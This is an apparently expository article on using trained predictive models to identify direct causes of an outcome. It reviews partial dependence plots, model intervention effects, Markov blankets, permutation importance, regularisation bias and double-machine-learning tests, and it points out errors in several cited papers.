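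A second result is that an exact model's MIE still equals the CDE when the model has extra features as inputs, provided the outcome does not affect them. Such features add no information about the outcome once the direct causes are known. A feature's CDE is zero if it is not a direct cause, and otherwise depends only on the values of the other direct causes.

The result does not determine the total effect. In the blood pressure system, the model's difference for exercise is −2 under either graph. The total effect of exercise is also −2 if weight affects exercise, but it is −5 if exercise affects weight. An analyst who doesn't know which graph is correct can report a direct effect but can't predict how much blood pressure would fall if someone exercised more.

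The assumption about direct causes is also demanding. An analyst must know that no direct cause is missing, though not every arrow among the features, and can seldom check this from the data. Li and colleagues accept that the assumptions need expert knowledge, and suggest that some bias may be tolerable where only the direction of an effect matters, for instance when a shop wants to know whether an action increases sales.

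### A test against dedicated estimators

Li and colleagues tested the result on simulated data. In their first system, a hidden variable affects five yes/no features, four of which are direct causes of the outcome:

Y = 1 + 1.5X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 1.5X₃ + 1.5X₄ + noise

They estimated the effect of X₁ with six ordinary predictive methods and five methods from the EconML software package that are designed to estimate causal effects, using 30 datasets at each sample size. The table gives the average error for six of the eleven methods when the four direct causes were the only inputs.

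| Method | 4,000 cases | 10,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (predictive) | 7.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Linear regression (predictive) | 7.4 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Decision tree (predictive) | 8.0 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Causal forest (dedicated) | 9.1 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Linear doubly robust learner (dedicated) | 10.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Forest doubly robust learner (dedicated) | 7.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

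The errors have no stated unit, so they are useful only for comparing the methods. At 20,000 cases, the standard deviations for these six range from 2.5 to 3.5, far larger than the differences between their errors. The predictive models did about as well as the dedicated estimators.

The test is easy for the predictive models because the outcome is a simple sum and each feature has the same effect in every case. The five features also do not affect one another in this system, so the direct and total effects of X₁ are both 1.5, and the experiment cannot show whether a method has confused the two. Li and colleagues report a similar match in a second system, where X₁ does affect other features.

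Every method did much worse with all the variables as inputs. At 20,000 cases, the errors of these six were between 28.7 and 30.0, almost the same as at 4,000. Li and colleagues conclude that using only direct causes greatly improves the estimates, but their published equations do not explain such a large gap. The one additional feature, X₅, carries no information about the outcome once the four direct causes are known, so including it should do little harm in a large dataset. The comparison between predictive and dedicated methods is therefore better supported than the comparison between sets of inputs.

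### Two readings of the partial dependence plot

The AMIE is also closely related to the partial dependence plot, a popular chart that shows a model's average prediction as one feature varies and the other features keep their values from the dataset. For a yes/no feature, the plot has two points, and the difference between them is the AMIE.

Zhao and Hastie observe that the formula for the plot is the same as the adjustment formula for the effect of an intervention. The plot therefore shows the total effect on the outcome if the model is accurate and the other features satisfy Pearl's back-door criterion:

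1. None of the other features is a descendant of the plotted one.
2. Together they block every back-door path, meaning every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the plotted feature.

Weight meets both conditions in the blood pressure system. Exercise fails the first, because weight is its descendant.

Zhao and Hastie apply the idea to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that air pollution does not affect any of the other recorded features, such as crime or distance from the city, and that these features block all back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the plots suggest that pollution has little effect on prices until it reaches a fairly high level, when prices drop. They leave open whether the drop is causal or due to confounding that the data do not capture.

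The first condition fails for distance from Boston's employment centres. Location can affect crime and many other things about an area, and none of those things is likely to affect location. Zhao and Hastie therefore read the total effect from the raw data, where prices are higher farther out. To see the direct effect, they use an individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate curve for each area while holding that area's other features fixed. Most of the curves fall with distance, mainly very close to the centres. They interpret this to mean that buyers will pay more to live near the centre if everything else is equal, but that in reality much else is worse there.

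Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) interpret partial dependence differently in *Causal Dependence Plots*. They add the model's prediction to a causal graph of the features, as a final variable that depends only on the inputs, and prove that a partial dependence plot shows a natural direct effect on the prediction. This is the effect of changing a feature while its mediators keep the values they would naturally have, instead of one value chosen for everyone. To show total effects, they let the other inputs respond as the causal graph requires before running the model.

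Their main example has parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise
S = F − P² + noise

Raising income from 0 to 1 lowers salary by 1 directly but raises funding by 2, so the total effect on salary is +1. A partial dependence plot for a model that has learned the second equation would slope downwards, even though richer parents lead to higher salaries over this range as a whole. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on such data, the plot of its direct dependence on income sloped upwards. The plot still described the forest correctly, but the forest had not learned the true equation.

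The two readings are compatible because Zhao and Hastie's describes effects on the outcome, while Loftus and colleagues' describes effects on the prediction. The latter holds for any model, however accurate. When the plotted feature affects none of the other inputs, its direct and total effects on the prediction are equal. If the model is also accurate and the other inputs block the back-door paths, the plot gives the total effect on the outcome too. When some of the other inputs are mediators, the plot gives only the feature's direct effect on the prediction. It also gives the direct effect on the outcome only under further conditions, such as those of Li and colleagues.

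When features interact, "direct effect" can still mean several different numbers. The earlier model gave a heart attack risk of 0.05 to people with neither smoking nor high blood pressure, 0.10 with high blood pressure only, 0.15 with smoking only, and 0.30 with both. Suppose these are the true risks, a random half of the population smokes, and smoking raises the share of people with high blood pressure from 40% to 60%.

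| Effect of smoking | Blood pressure in the comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CDE | Normal for everyone | 0.10 |
| CDE | High for everyone | 0.20 |
| Natural direct effect | As it would be if nobody smoked | 0.14 |
| AMIE | As it is in the population | 0.15 |
| Total effect | Free to respond to smoking | 0.17 |

The AMIE differs slightly from the usual textbook natural direct effect because half the people whose blood pressure is used in the average already smoke. Loftus and colleagues use the values observed in the dataset, so their version of the natural direct effect is also 0.15.

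### Explaining an effect instead of a prediction

In this example, high blood pressure doubles the direct effect of smoking, from 0.10 to 0.20, which makes it an effect modifier. The system with exercise and weight has no effect modifier. Weight has a large influence on the prediction, but an hour of exercise directly lowers blood pressure by 2 at any weight. A feature that helps explain a prediction may therefore be irrelevant to explaining an effect.

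Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in their August preprint *CAS*, distinguish explaining a prediction from explaining an intervention. Standard explanation methods divide up f(x) − f_base, the gap between the model's prediction for a person and a reference prediction. An explanation of an intervention has to start from a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), the expected difference between two potential outcomes for people like that person.

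One of their methods, Feature-CAS, uses a model to estimate each person's CATE for a chosen treatment from their characteristics, then divides that estimate among the characteristics with Shapley values. A characteristic with a high score helps explain why the estimated effect varies between people. Georgiades and Varnava stress that a high score does not mean that changing the characteristic would change the outcome by the amount of the score.

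They compare this with Shapley values for an ordinary predictive model on two datasets:

- The first has 9,915 records on American savers. The treatment is eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace pension plan, and the outcome is net financial assets. Having an individual retirement account ranks second among the features that explain predicted assets, but seventh among those that explain the effect of eligibility.
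- The second has 5,099 records from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work. Having exactly one dependent ranks thirteenth for predicting how long someone stays unemployed and second for explaining the effect of the bonus.

The first shift makes sense, since people with retirement accounts tend to have more savings whether or not their employer offers a plan. The exact ranks are less certain, especially in Pennsylvania, where the top three characteristics have scores of 0.123, 0.121 and 0.108. Their intervals overlap and don't include the uncertainty from refitting the models. When Georgiades and Varnava repeated the estimation with five random splits of the data, the effect for one typical person averaged −0.155, with a standard deviation of 0.120, compared with −0.075 in their main run.

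## When a non-zero effect marks a direct cause

In the smoking example, the four measures of a direct effect range from 0.10 to 0.20, and none of them is zero. An analyst who only wants to know whether smoking is a direct cause doesn't have to choose between them. In their Theorem 1, Cheng and colleagues set out when an average model intervention effect (AMIE) can settle this simpler question. They make four assumptions:

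- The data and the causal graph are faithful to each other, so the data contain exactly the independences that the graph implies.
- The model reproduces the true probabilities of the outcome given the features (the exact-model assumption).
- There are no unobserved variables.
- None of the features is a descendant of the outcome.

The theorem is that, under these assumptions, a feature's AMIE is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the outcome.

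### The proof

Suppose that a feature Xᵢ is not a direct cause of Y. Then all the direct causes are among the other features, X′. Since Xᵢ is not a descendant of Y either, the Markov condition makes it independent of Y once the values of X′ are known:

P(y | Xᵢ = 1, x′) = P(y | Xᵢ = 0, x′) for every x′

An exact model has the same probabilities, so the model intervention effect (MIE) is zero in every case, and so is the mean.

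Now suppose that Xᵢ is a direct cause of Y. An arrow joins them, and conditioning on other variables can't block it. By faithfulness, Xᵢ and Y are therefore dependent given X′, so the two probabilities above differ for at least one x′. The model reproduces that difference as a non-zero MIE. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the AMIE must also be non-zero, but they give no argument for this step, and a mean of non-zero numbers can be zero.

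The argument about non-causes doesn't depend on faithfulness. Every direct cause of the outcome must be observed, as Li and colleagues assumed in their earlier paper, but other variables need not be.

### An older result about relevant features

Much of the theorem follows from work on feature selection, the choice of inputs for a predictive model. Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Using Markov Blankets for Causal Structure Learning*, call a feature strongly relevant if it carries information about the outcome that no other variable carries. Strong relevance is the opposite of conditional irrelevance, so with an exact model, a yes/no feature is strongly relevant if and only if its MIE is non-zero for at least one combination of the other features.

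The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of variables that holds all the information about Y available from the rest of the system. In a faithful causal graph, it consists of Y's parents, its children and its children's other parents (spouses). According to Pellet and Elisseeff, Tsamardinos and Aliferis showed in *Towards Principled Feature Selection* (2003) that the Markov blanket is exactly the set of strongly relevant features if the distribution is faithful. *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) derives the same equivalence from information theory.

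If the features include no descendants of Y, then Y has no children among them and therefore no spouses, so the blanket contains only its parents. Apart from the averaging, Theorem 1 follows immediately. Cheng and colleagues' contribution is to connect this result to a calculation people already use to explain models.

Li and colleagues instead use existing search algorithms to find the parents, then train a model on those features alone. Under their assumptions, the parents are exactly the features that stay dependent on Y whichever subset of the other features an analyst conditions on. The AMIE requires no search, because the model conditions on all the other features at once, but this makes the AMIE harder to estimate when the data contain few cases of each combination of feature values.

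Faithfulness matters because without it there may be more than one Markov blanket. According to *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021), the strongly relevant features are those that belong to every minimal blanket. In the earlier example of two identical features, each forms a minimal blanket on its own, so neither is strongly relevant. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) also notes that feature-selection algorithms can fail to find the direct causes when faithfulness does not hold.

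### Features that the outcome affects

The assumption about descendants is essential. Suppose half the patients in a dataset have an infection, and a test gives the correct result for 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. An exact model with the test result as its only input predicts a 0.9 probability of infection after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one, so the AMIE of the test result is 0.8. But the test result's causal effect on infection is 0, because changing the result would not infect or cure anyone.

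A descendant can also give a non-zero effect to a feature that is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. In an example from Li and colleagues, the quality of a wine affects its price, and so does the market where the bottle is sold. Suppose good and poor wines are equally common, as are cheap and expensive markets, and quality is unrelated to market. The invented probabilities of a high price are:

| Wine | Cheap market | Expensive market |
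|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Among high-priced bottles, the probability that the wine is good is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.83 in the cheap market and 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.64 in the expensive one. Among low-priced bottles, the figures are 0.36 and 0.17. An exact model with price and market as inputs therefore lowers its prediction by 0.19 at either price when the market changes from cheap to expensive. The market is a spouse of quality and does not affect it. Its MIE would be zero if price were not an input.

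The data alone cannot show whether a feature is a descendant of the outcome Y. *DRCFS* (Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues, 2023) proves this with two systems. In one, X has a variance of 1, and Y is X plus independent noise with a variance of 1. In the other, Y has a variance of 2, and X is half of Y plus independent noise with a variance of 0.5. If the variables are normally distributed with mean zero, both systems produce the same joint distribution. In both, a perfect model's prediction of Y rises by 1 for each unit of X. But intervening to raise X by 1 would raise Y by 1 in the first system and leave it unchanged in the second.

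### How much time order can settle

The analyst therefore needs outside knowledge, most obviously about the order of events. An effect can't come before its cause, so a feature whose value was set before the outcome occurred can't be a descendant of the outcome. Cheng and colleagues think experts in a field generally know which variables come before the outcome.

The dates in a database are a less reliable guide to whether a feature is a descendant of the outcome. A tumour may cause weight loss months before a doctor diagnoses the cancer. If the outcome is having a tumour, weight loss is a descendant despite its earlier date. If the outcome is the diagnosis, weight loss need not be a descendant, but the tumour is then a common cause of both that is missing from the data. Similar problems arise when staff update a record after the outcome, or when a feature is averaged over a year that includes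 time after the outcome.

Even reliable dates don't rule out confounding, so the analyst must justify the assumption about unobserved variables separately.

Even so, this is much less than a full causal graph requires. Cheng and colleagues count m ordered pairs of variables for m features, compared with about m²/2 for a full graph. With 20 features, that is 20 pairs compared with exactly 210, counting the outcome as a variable. A full graph also requires the analyst to know which of the 210 pairs have an arrow between them.

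Cheng and colleagues give the example of predicting how much of a protein a cell produces from the activity of its genes. Biologists know that genes produce proteins, but many of the causal relationships among the genes are unknown. Some proteins also switch genes on or off, so if the predicted protein affects one of the measured genes, that gene's activity may be a descendant of the outcome. The biologist would then need to measure the genes before the protein could affect them.

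The assumption is safest when the outcome is a label that someone assigns after seeing the features, as when people sort photographs into categories, because the label can't affect the photograph. Cheng and colleagues include this as a second scenario, in which a non-zero AMIE identifies a direct cause of the label. A photograph's background would be a direct cause of the label if it influenced the people sorting, even if it had no effect on the object in the picture.

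### When positive and negative effects cancel

The last step of the proof is unsupported and still needs checking. In the earlier two-coin example, each coin is a direct cause with an AMIE of zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because neither coin alone is associated with the outcome. Pellet and Elisseeff use this pattern, known as XOR, as an example of a faithfulness violation.

A real counterexample has to satisfy all four assumptions. Suppose a drug affects the risk of a complication differently in people with and without a certain genetic variant. Doctors know this and prescribe the drug mostly to people with the variant. The invented figures for 1,000 patients are:

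| Variant | Drug | Patients | Patients with the complication | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 200 | 0.5 |

The drug raises the risk by 0.4 for people without the variant and lowers it by 0.4 for people with it. Since half the patients have the variant, its AMIE is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0

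Suppose that the variant affects who gets the drug, that both affect the complication, and that nothing else is involved except independent chance. In this graph, an arrow joins every pair of variables, so faithfulness requires that the data contain no independences at all. They contain none:

- The variant is present in 80% of patients on the drug and 20% of the others.
- The complication occurs in 52% of patients on the drug and 34% of the others.
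- It also occurs in 58% of people with the variant and 28% of people without it.
- Each pair of variables is still associated among patients with the same value of the third.

An exact model reproduces the risks in the table, and neither feature is a descendant of the complication. All the assumptions hold and the drug is a direct cause, but its AMIE is zero. The "if" part of Theorem 1 is therefore false as stated.

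Whether the effects cancel also depends on who is in the dataset. If a share q of patients has the variant, the AMIE of the drug is 0.4 × (1 − 2q). It is +0.08 at a clinic where 40% of patients have the variant and −0.08 where 60% do, although the drug affects each kind of patient in the same way at both clinics. Whenever a feature raises the outcome's probability in some groups and lowers it in others, some mix of those groups gives an AMIE of zero, and similar mixes give values too small to distinguish from zero in an ordinary dataset. Cheng and colleagues could add an assumption that rules out exact cancellation, on the grounds that it is as unlikely a coincidence as a violation of faithfulness, but that assumption would not rule out these near-zero values.

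The "only if" part still holds, because a feature that is not a direct cause has an MIE of zero in every case, so its AMIE is also zero. Under the theorem's assumptions, a non-zero AMIE still proves that a feature is a direct cause, but an AMIE of zero does not prove that it isn't.

### Averaging the size of the effects

The theorem becomes correct if the analyst averages the absolute values or the squares of the MIEs. These are never negative, so their mean is non-zero exactly when some combination of the other features has a non-zero MIE. The proof shows that such a combination exists for a direct cause. For the drug, the mean absolute effect is 0.4 and the mean squared effect is 0.16.

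Quinzan and colleagues had already published a squared measure of this kind. They compare the expected outcome given all the features with the expected outcome given all except the one under study:

χ = mean of (E[Y | xᵢ, x′] − E[Y | x′])²

For a yes/no feature, χ equals the mean of p(1 − p) × MIE², where p is the share of cases with the feature among those with the same x′. In the drug example, p is 0.2 without the variant and 0.8 with it, so p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both groups and χ is 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.026. Groups in which everyone or nobody has the feature provide no comparison, and the factor p(1 − p) gives them zero weight.

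Quinzan and colleagues prove that χ is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause, under these conditions:

1. The outcome is a function of its direct causes plus noise.
2. The noise is independent of all the features.
3. The outcome has no direct effect on any feature.

A yes/no outcome doesn't generally meet the first condition, but the argument about squares also works for probabilities. The features may have hidden common causes or affect one another in cycles.

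Quinzan and colleagues don't assume faithfulness, and the repaired theorem holds without it. Under the theorem's other assumptions, an exact model's MIE equals the controlled direct effect. A direct cause must therefore have a non-zero MIE somewhere, provided that both values of the feature occur with every combination of the other features. In the earlier thermostat example, outdoor and indoor temperature have no association, but a model that also has the heating as an input would show the direct effect of half a degree indoors per degree outdoors, as long as the heating sometimes varies for reasons other than outdoor temperature.

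*Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search* (2020) also finds direct causes without assuming faithfulness, provided the outcome depends linearly on them. A feature's direct effect is then the same in every case, so positive effects in some cases can't cancel negative effects in others.

Statistical tests of conditional independence can have the same weakness as the AMIE. One such test, Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure (2020), averages the covariance that remains between a feature and the outcome after accounting for the other features. For the drug, this covariance is +0.064 without the variant and −0.064 with it, so the average is zero. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (2026) calls tests of this kind "mean-zero" tests and notes that they cannot detect a dependence that averages to zero.

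In *The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure*, Scheidegger, Hörrmann and Bühlmann (2021) multiply the covariances by weights before averaging them. In the drug example, a weight of −1 for people with the variant gives an average of 0.064. For yes/no or categorical variables, one version of their test has power against every kind of dependence.

Measured quantities cause two further problems. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) gives the example Y = X² + noise, where X is normally distributed around zero. The covariance of X and Y is zero although X changes the average of Y, and weighting doesn't help. Similarly, an analyst who compares X = 1 with a baseline of −1 would find no change in the prediction. Comparing two values is enough for a yes/no feature, but a measured feature may require comparing many.

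The other problem concerns measured outcomes, where the MIE compares expected values. Suppose a gambler bets £1 or £2 on a fair coin and wins or loses that amount. The size of the bet is a direct cause of the result, but the expected result is £0 for both bets. Every MIE is zero, so squaring them does not reveal the effect. Quinzan and colleagues exclude this case by requiring noise that is independent of the features.

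Averaging sizes also stops estimation errors in opposite directions from cancelling, so a feature with no effect will usually get a small positive score. And it reveals opposite effects only if the model can represent them. A logistic regression without an interaction term, fitted to the 1,000 patients, predicts a risk of 0.28 without the variant and 0.58 with it, whether or not the patient takes the drug. All its MIEs for the drug are zero because it violates the exact-model assumption.

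### The simulation

Cheng and colleagues tested Theorem 1 on data from random causal graphs with 40, 60 or 80 nodes and two, four or six times as many edges as nodes. The outcome was the last node, which had no children. They generated datasets of 10,000 cases, trained a logistic regression and a random forest on each, and compared the features that had non-zero AMIEs with the true direct causes. The table gives their measure of agreement, which they call consistency, as an average percentage over 30 datasets.

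| Model | Nodes | 2 edges per node | 4 edges per node | 6 edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40 | 98.0 | 92.9 | 92.1 |
| Logistic regression | 60 | 98.0 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
| Logistic regression | 80 | 99.0 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
| Random forest | 40 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| Random forest | 60 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 94.0 |
| Random forest | 80 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 95.2 |

The percentages fall as the graphs become denser, perhaps because when there are many direct causes, each has a smaller effect and is easier to miss. Most of the standard deviations are between 6 and 9 percentage points, so results varied considerably from one dataset to another. Cheng and colleagues take the high averages as demonstrating that the theorem is correct.

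However, the formula they print for consistency can't have produced these figures. It is |S₁ ∪ S₂| / |S₁|, where S₁ is the set of true direct causes and S₂ is the set of features with non-zero AMIEs. The union contains every member of S₁, so the ratio can't be below 100%, yet 17 of the 18 averages are. They presumably meant the intersection, |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁|, which is recall, the share of true causes that the method finds. A column headed "Rec Rate" in one of their later tables supports this reading.

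Recall does not count false positives. In a graph with 79 features and 8 direct causes, a method that gave every feature a non-zero AMIE would have 100% recall but be wrong about 71 features. If the experiment measures recall, it tests only whether direct causes have non-zero AMIEs, not whether other features have AMIEs of zero. An analyst who takes a non-zero effect as a sign of a direct cause relies on that second part of the theorem.

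It is also unclear what counts as "non-zero". In a finite dataset, a logistic regression almost never gives a feature a coefficient of exactly zero, so almost every feature would count as a cause and recall would be close to 100%. The lower percentages suggest that Cheng and colleagues used a cut-off, but they don't state one. If they selected as many features as there were true causes, each missed cause would mean one false positive, and the results would be stronger evidence for the theorem.

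They also do not state how each node's value depended on its parents. If each cause always changed the outcome's probability in the same direction, opposite effects could not have cancelled, and the simulation could not have revealed the error in the theorem.

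## Errors that come from the trained model

Theorem 1 assumes that the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly, but a real model only estimates them from a limited number of cases. Even when every causal condition holds, it may show an effect for a feature that has none, or miss the effect of a real cause.

### Features that move together

Suppose doctors almost always prescribe two drugs together, and neither drug affects the outcome, which occurs in 30% of patients. Of 1,000 patients, 495 take both drugs, 495 take neither, 5 take only the first and 5 take only the second. To find the first drug's model intervention effect (MIE), an analyst has to compare patients on both drugs with those on the second alone, or patients on the first alone with those on neither, and each comparison depends on a group of five patients.

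If the model learns the share of patients with the outcome in each group, the drug's average effect (AMIE) has a standard error of about 0.15 in the unbalanced data. With 250 patients in each group, the standard error would be about 0.03. A real effect of 0.1 would be easy to detect in the balanced data but hard to distinguish from noise in the unbalanced data.

Overlap barely holds here. It would fail completely if no patient took one drug without the other. The exact-model assumption would not help, because a combination that never occurs has no true probability for the model to reproduce. Most models would still return a prediction for that combination by extrapolating from the rest of the data, and the accuracy of that prediction depends on the type of model.

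Permutation importance is a common measure that shuffles one feature's column and records how much the model's error grows. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) attribute misleading results from this measure to extrapolation. For example, in a model with gender and pregnancy as inputs, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Their criticism also applies to partial dependence plots, and therefore to the AMIE.

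They simulated 2,000 cases with ten features, each ranging evenly from 0 to 1, and this outcome:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 50 simulated datasets with ten features. Features x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. The first five features have equal coefficients, so they should tie for importance, and they did when all ten features were independent. With the correlation, x₁ and x₂ ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the forests and networks, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

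More data only partly solved the problem. In a variant where x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, their average rank should have been 4, counting up from the least important feature. At high correlations, their actual average rank fell as the datasets grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, but never below 5.

A smaller simulation is closer to the search for direct causes. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, x₂ has no effect, and the two features again have a correlation of 0.9. A random forest trained on 200 cases is roughly right where there are data, but there are almost none where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. Each tree in the forest divides the cases into rectangular regions and predicts the average outcome in each, so the region that covers that corner must also include cases from outside it. The prediction there is high in trees where those cases have high values of both features, and low in trees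 where they have low values of both. The forest averages its trees, so lowering x₂ while x₁ stays high lowers the prediction, and x₂ looks like a direct cause.

Predictions for the empty corners varied widely between 100 neural networks trained on the same kind of data. Linear regression did well in the larger simulation because it extends a straight line and the true relationship was linear, but it would give wrong answers if the relationship were curved.

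Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that stay within the range of the data. An analyst can drop the feature and retrain the model, retrain it with the feature's column shuffled, or replace the feature's values with others that are plausible given the rest of the case. Each takes more work because it requires either another model or an estimate of how the features depend on one another. In hourly records of bicycle hire, temperature ranked high when Hooker and Mentch only shuffled its column but low when they also retrained the forest, probably because other columns supplied much of the same information.

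*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three further remedies. Two replace unrestricted shuffling with values that respect the dependence between features. The third keeps each altered case close to a real one by restricting the design of accumulated local effects plots, which add up changes in the prediction over small steps. A yes/no feature has no small steps, so these plots are of little use for an MIE that moves from 0 to 1.

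### One-hot coding

One-hot coding turns a feature with several categories into a separate yes/no column for each category. Overlap fails completely with this coding because exactly one of these columns is 1 in any real case. Cheng and colleagues code their Insurance data this way, which produces 80 columns from a network of 26 variables.

Four columns record the damage to the insured car, and changing only one of them can produce a car with both severe damage and none, as in the earlier example. Changing "severe" to 0 for a severely damaged car leaves it in no damage category. For any column and any car, the MIE is therefore computed from one real input and one impossible input.

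Any three of these four columns determine the fourth, so each column is independent of the outcome given the others, even though damage is a direct cause of the cost. This independence comes from the coding, not the causal graph, so it violates faithfulness, and Theorem 1 can't apply to these columns.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. Two columns record whether there was a theft, one for "true" and one for "false", and both have an AMIE of 0.0652 in Cheng and colleagues' logistic regression. This would be expected if the columns had equal and opposite coefficients and the table left out the signs. The coefficient of "true" is 3.03, so the coefficient of "false" would be −3.03.

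Suppose the model predicts a probability of 0.02, or log-odds of −4, for a car without a theft. Switching on "true" alone raises the probability to 0.28. A real theft would also switch off "false", which would raise the probability to 0.89. The MIE is less than a third of the change in the prediction for a real theft.

An analyst can avoid the problem by changing the columns together, for instance by switching "none" off whenever she switches "severe" on. A feature with two categories needs only one column.

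### Regularisation

Many training methods penalise large coefficients because these often fit noise in the data. This penalty, called regularisation, can distort the estimated effects even in a very large dataset.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The outcome is y = x₁ + noise, so x₁ has an effect of 1 and x₂ has none. Ridge regression chooses the coefficients b₁ and b₂ that minimise a sum such as

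mean squared error + 0.1 × (b₁² + b₂²)

With unlimited data, the result is b₁ = 0.725 and b₂ = 0.225. The model understates the effect of x₁, the real cause, by more than a quarter and assigns an effect to x₂, which has none. This happens because the penalty depends on squares, so it is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one, and x₂ is similar enough to x₁ to replace part of its contribution to the prediction. If the features were uncorrelated, the coefficients would be 0.91 and 0.

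The lasso penalises absolute values instead. With a penalty of 0.2 × (|b₁| + |b₂|), it gives b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0, which understates the effect of x₁ but correctly leaves x₂ out. If x₂ had a real effect of 0.05, the lasso would still set b₂ to 0 and would raise b₁ to 0.945. So a lasso coefficient of 0 doesn't prove that a feature has no effect.

*Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search* describes this bias as a critical issue for finding causes. Analysts cannot always remove the penalty, because with more features than cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients predict the training data equally well. The distortion usually shrinks as datasets grow, since analysts tend to choose weaker penalties when they have more data.

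### Telling a small effect from zero

Even without a penalty, fitted effects are almost never exactly zero. An analyst who applies Theorem 1 therefore needs a cut-off or a statistical test, and Cheng and colleagues give neither.

The cut-off for marking a feature as a direct cause has to depend on the standard error of each estimate, as it does in a statistical test, rather than be the same for all features. In the balanced version of the two-drug data, the AMIE of a drug with no effect lies within 0.057 of zero in about 95% of datasets. In the unbalanced version, a cut-off of 0.057 would wrongly mark the drug as a direct cause about 70% of the time.

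Testing many features also makes false positives likely. If 8 of 79 features are direct causes, tests at the 5% level will wrongly select three or four of the other 71 on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The less strict Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features, even when the tests depend on one another.

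### Tests based on double machine learning

Such tests need estimates with reliable standard errors, which regularised models do not provide on their own. Double machine learning corrects for much of the bias by combining two models. *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search* uses it to test each feature Xⱼ, assuming that the outcome depends linearly on its direct causes:

1. Split the cases into several parts and set one part aside.
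2. On the remaining parts, train one model to predict the outcome from all the features except Xⱼ, and another to predict Xⱼ from those same features.
3. For each case in the part set aside, multiply the two models' prediction errors together.
4. Repeat this with each part in turn and average the products.
5. Select Xⱼ if the average is too many standard errors from zero. The limit is 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level, and higher after a Bonferroni correction.

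Splitting the data matters because a model's errors on its own training cases are misleadingly small. If X′ stands for the other features and θⱼ for the direct effect of Xⱼ, the average product estimates

E[(Y − E[Y | X′])(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X′])] = θⱼ × E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X′])²]

The last factor measures how much of the variation in Xⱼ the other features cannot predict. If it is above zero, the whole expression is zero exactly when the direct effect is zero. One-hot columns break this condition because the other columns predict each one perfectly.

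In the ridge example, the correct values are 0.19 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Suppose both models in step 2 are ridge regressions with the same penalty of 0.1. When the analyst tests x₂, the first model's coefficient is wrong by 0.091 and the second's by 0.082. The bias in the result for x₂ is the product of these errors, 0.007. The result for x₁ is 0.197. So x₂, which has no effect, scores about 4% as much as x₁, the real cause, compared with 31% when the analyst reads the ridge coefficients directly.

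Quinzan and colleagues apply the same approach to their squared measure χ, which also detects opposite effects that would cancel in an average. They rewrite it as a difference between two means:

χ = E[Y × E[Y | X]] − E[Y × E[Y | X′]]

where X includes the feature under test and X′ does not. This difference is also the amount by which the mean squared error of the best possible model grows when it loses the feature. Dropping the feature and retraining, as Hooker and Mentch suggest, therefore estimates the same quantity if the error is squared.

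To estimate each mean, Quinzan and colleagues train a model on part of the data and calculate the average of

Y × ĝ + α̂ × (Y − ĝ)

on the rest. Here ĝ is the model's prediction and α̂ is a second estimated function that corrects for errors in ĝ, so the bias is again a product of two errors. (Their printed algorithm has a minus sign before Y × α̂, which doesn't match their derivation.) A paired t-test then compares the two means, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure adjusts for the number of features.

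When a feature is not a direct cause, the best predictions with and without it are identical in every case, so the differences in the t-test consist entirely of training error. The usual normal approximation then has no firm basis, which makes it hard to guarantee the test's rate of false positives. The covariance test avoids this problem because its products still vary from case to case, but it can miss effects that cancel out.

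### How well the tests find direct causes

*Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search* compares its method with eleven others on 72,000 simulated graphs. The table gives F1 scores for five of the twelve. A high F1 score means a method found most of the direct causes and selected few other features.

| Method | 100 cases | 500 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double machine learning | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
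| Lasso alone | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shah and Peters's covariance test | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| LiNGAM (learns the whole graph) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| PC algorithm (learns the whole graph) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

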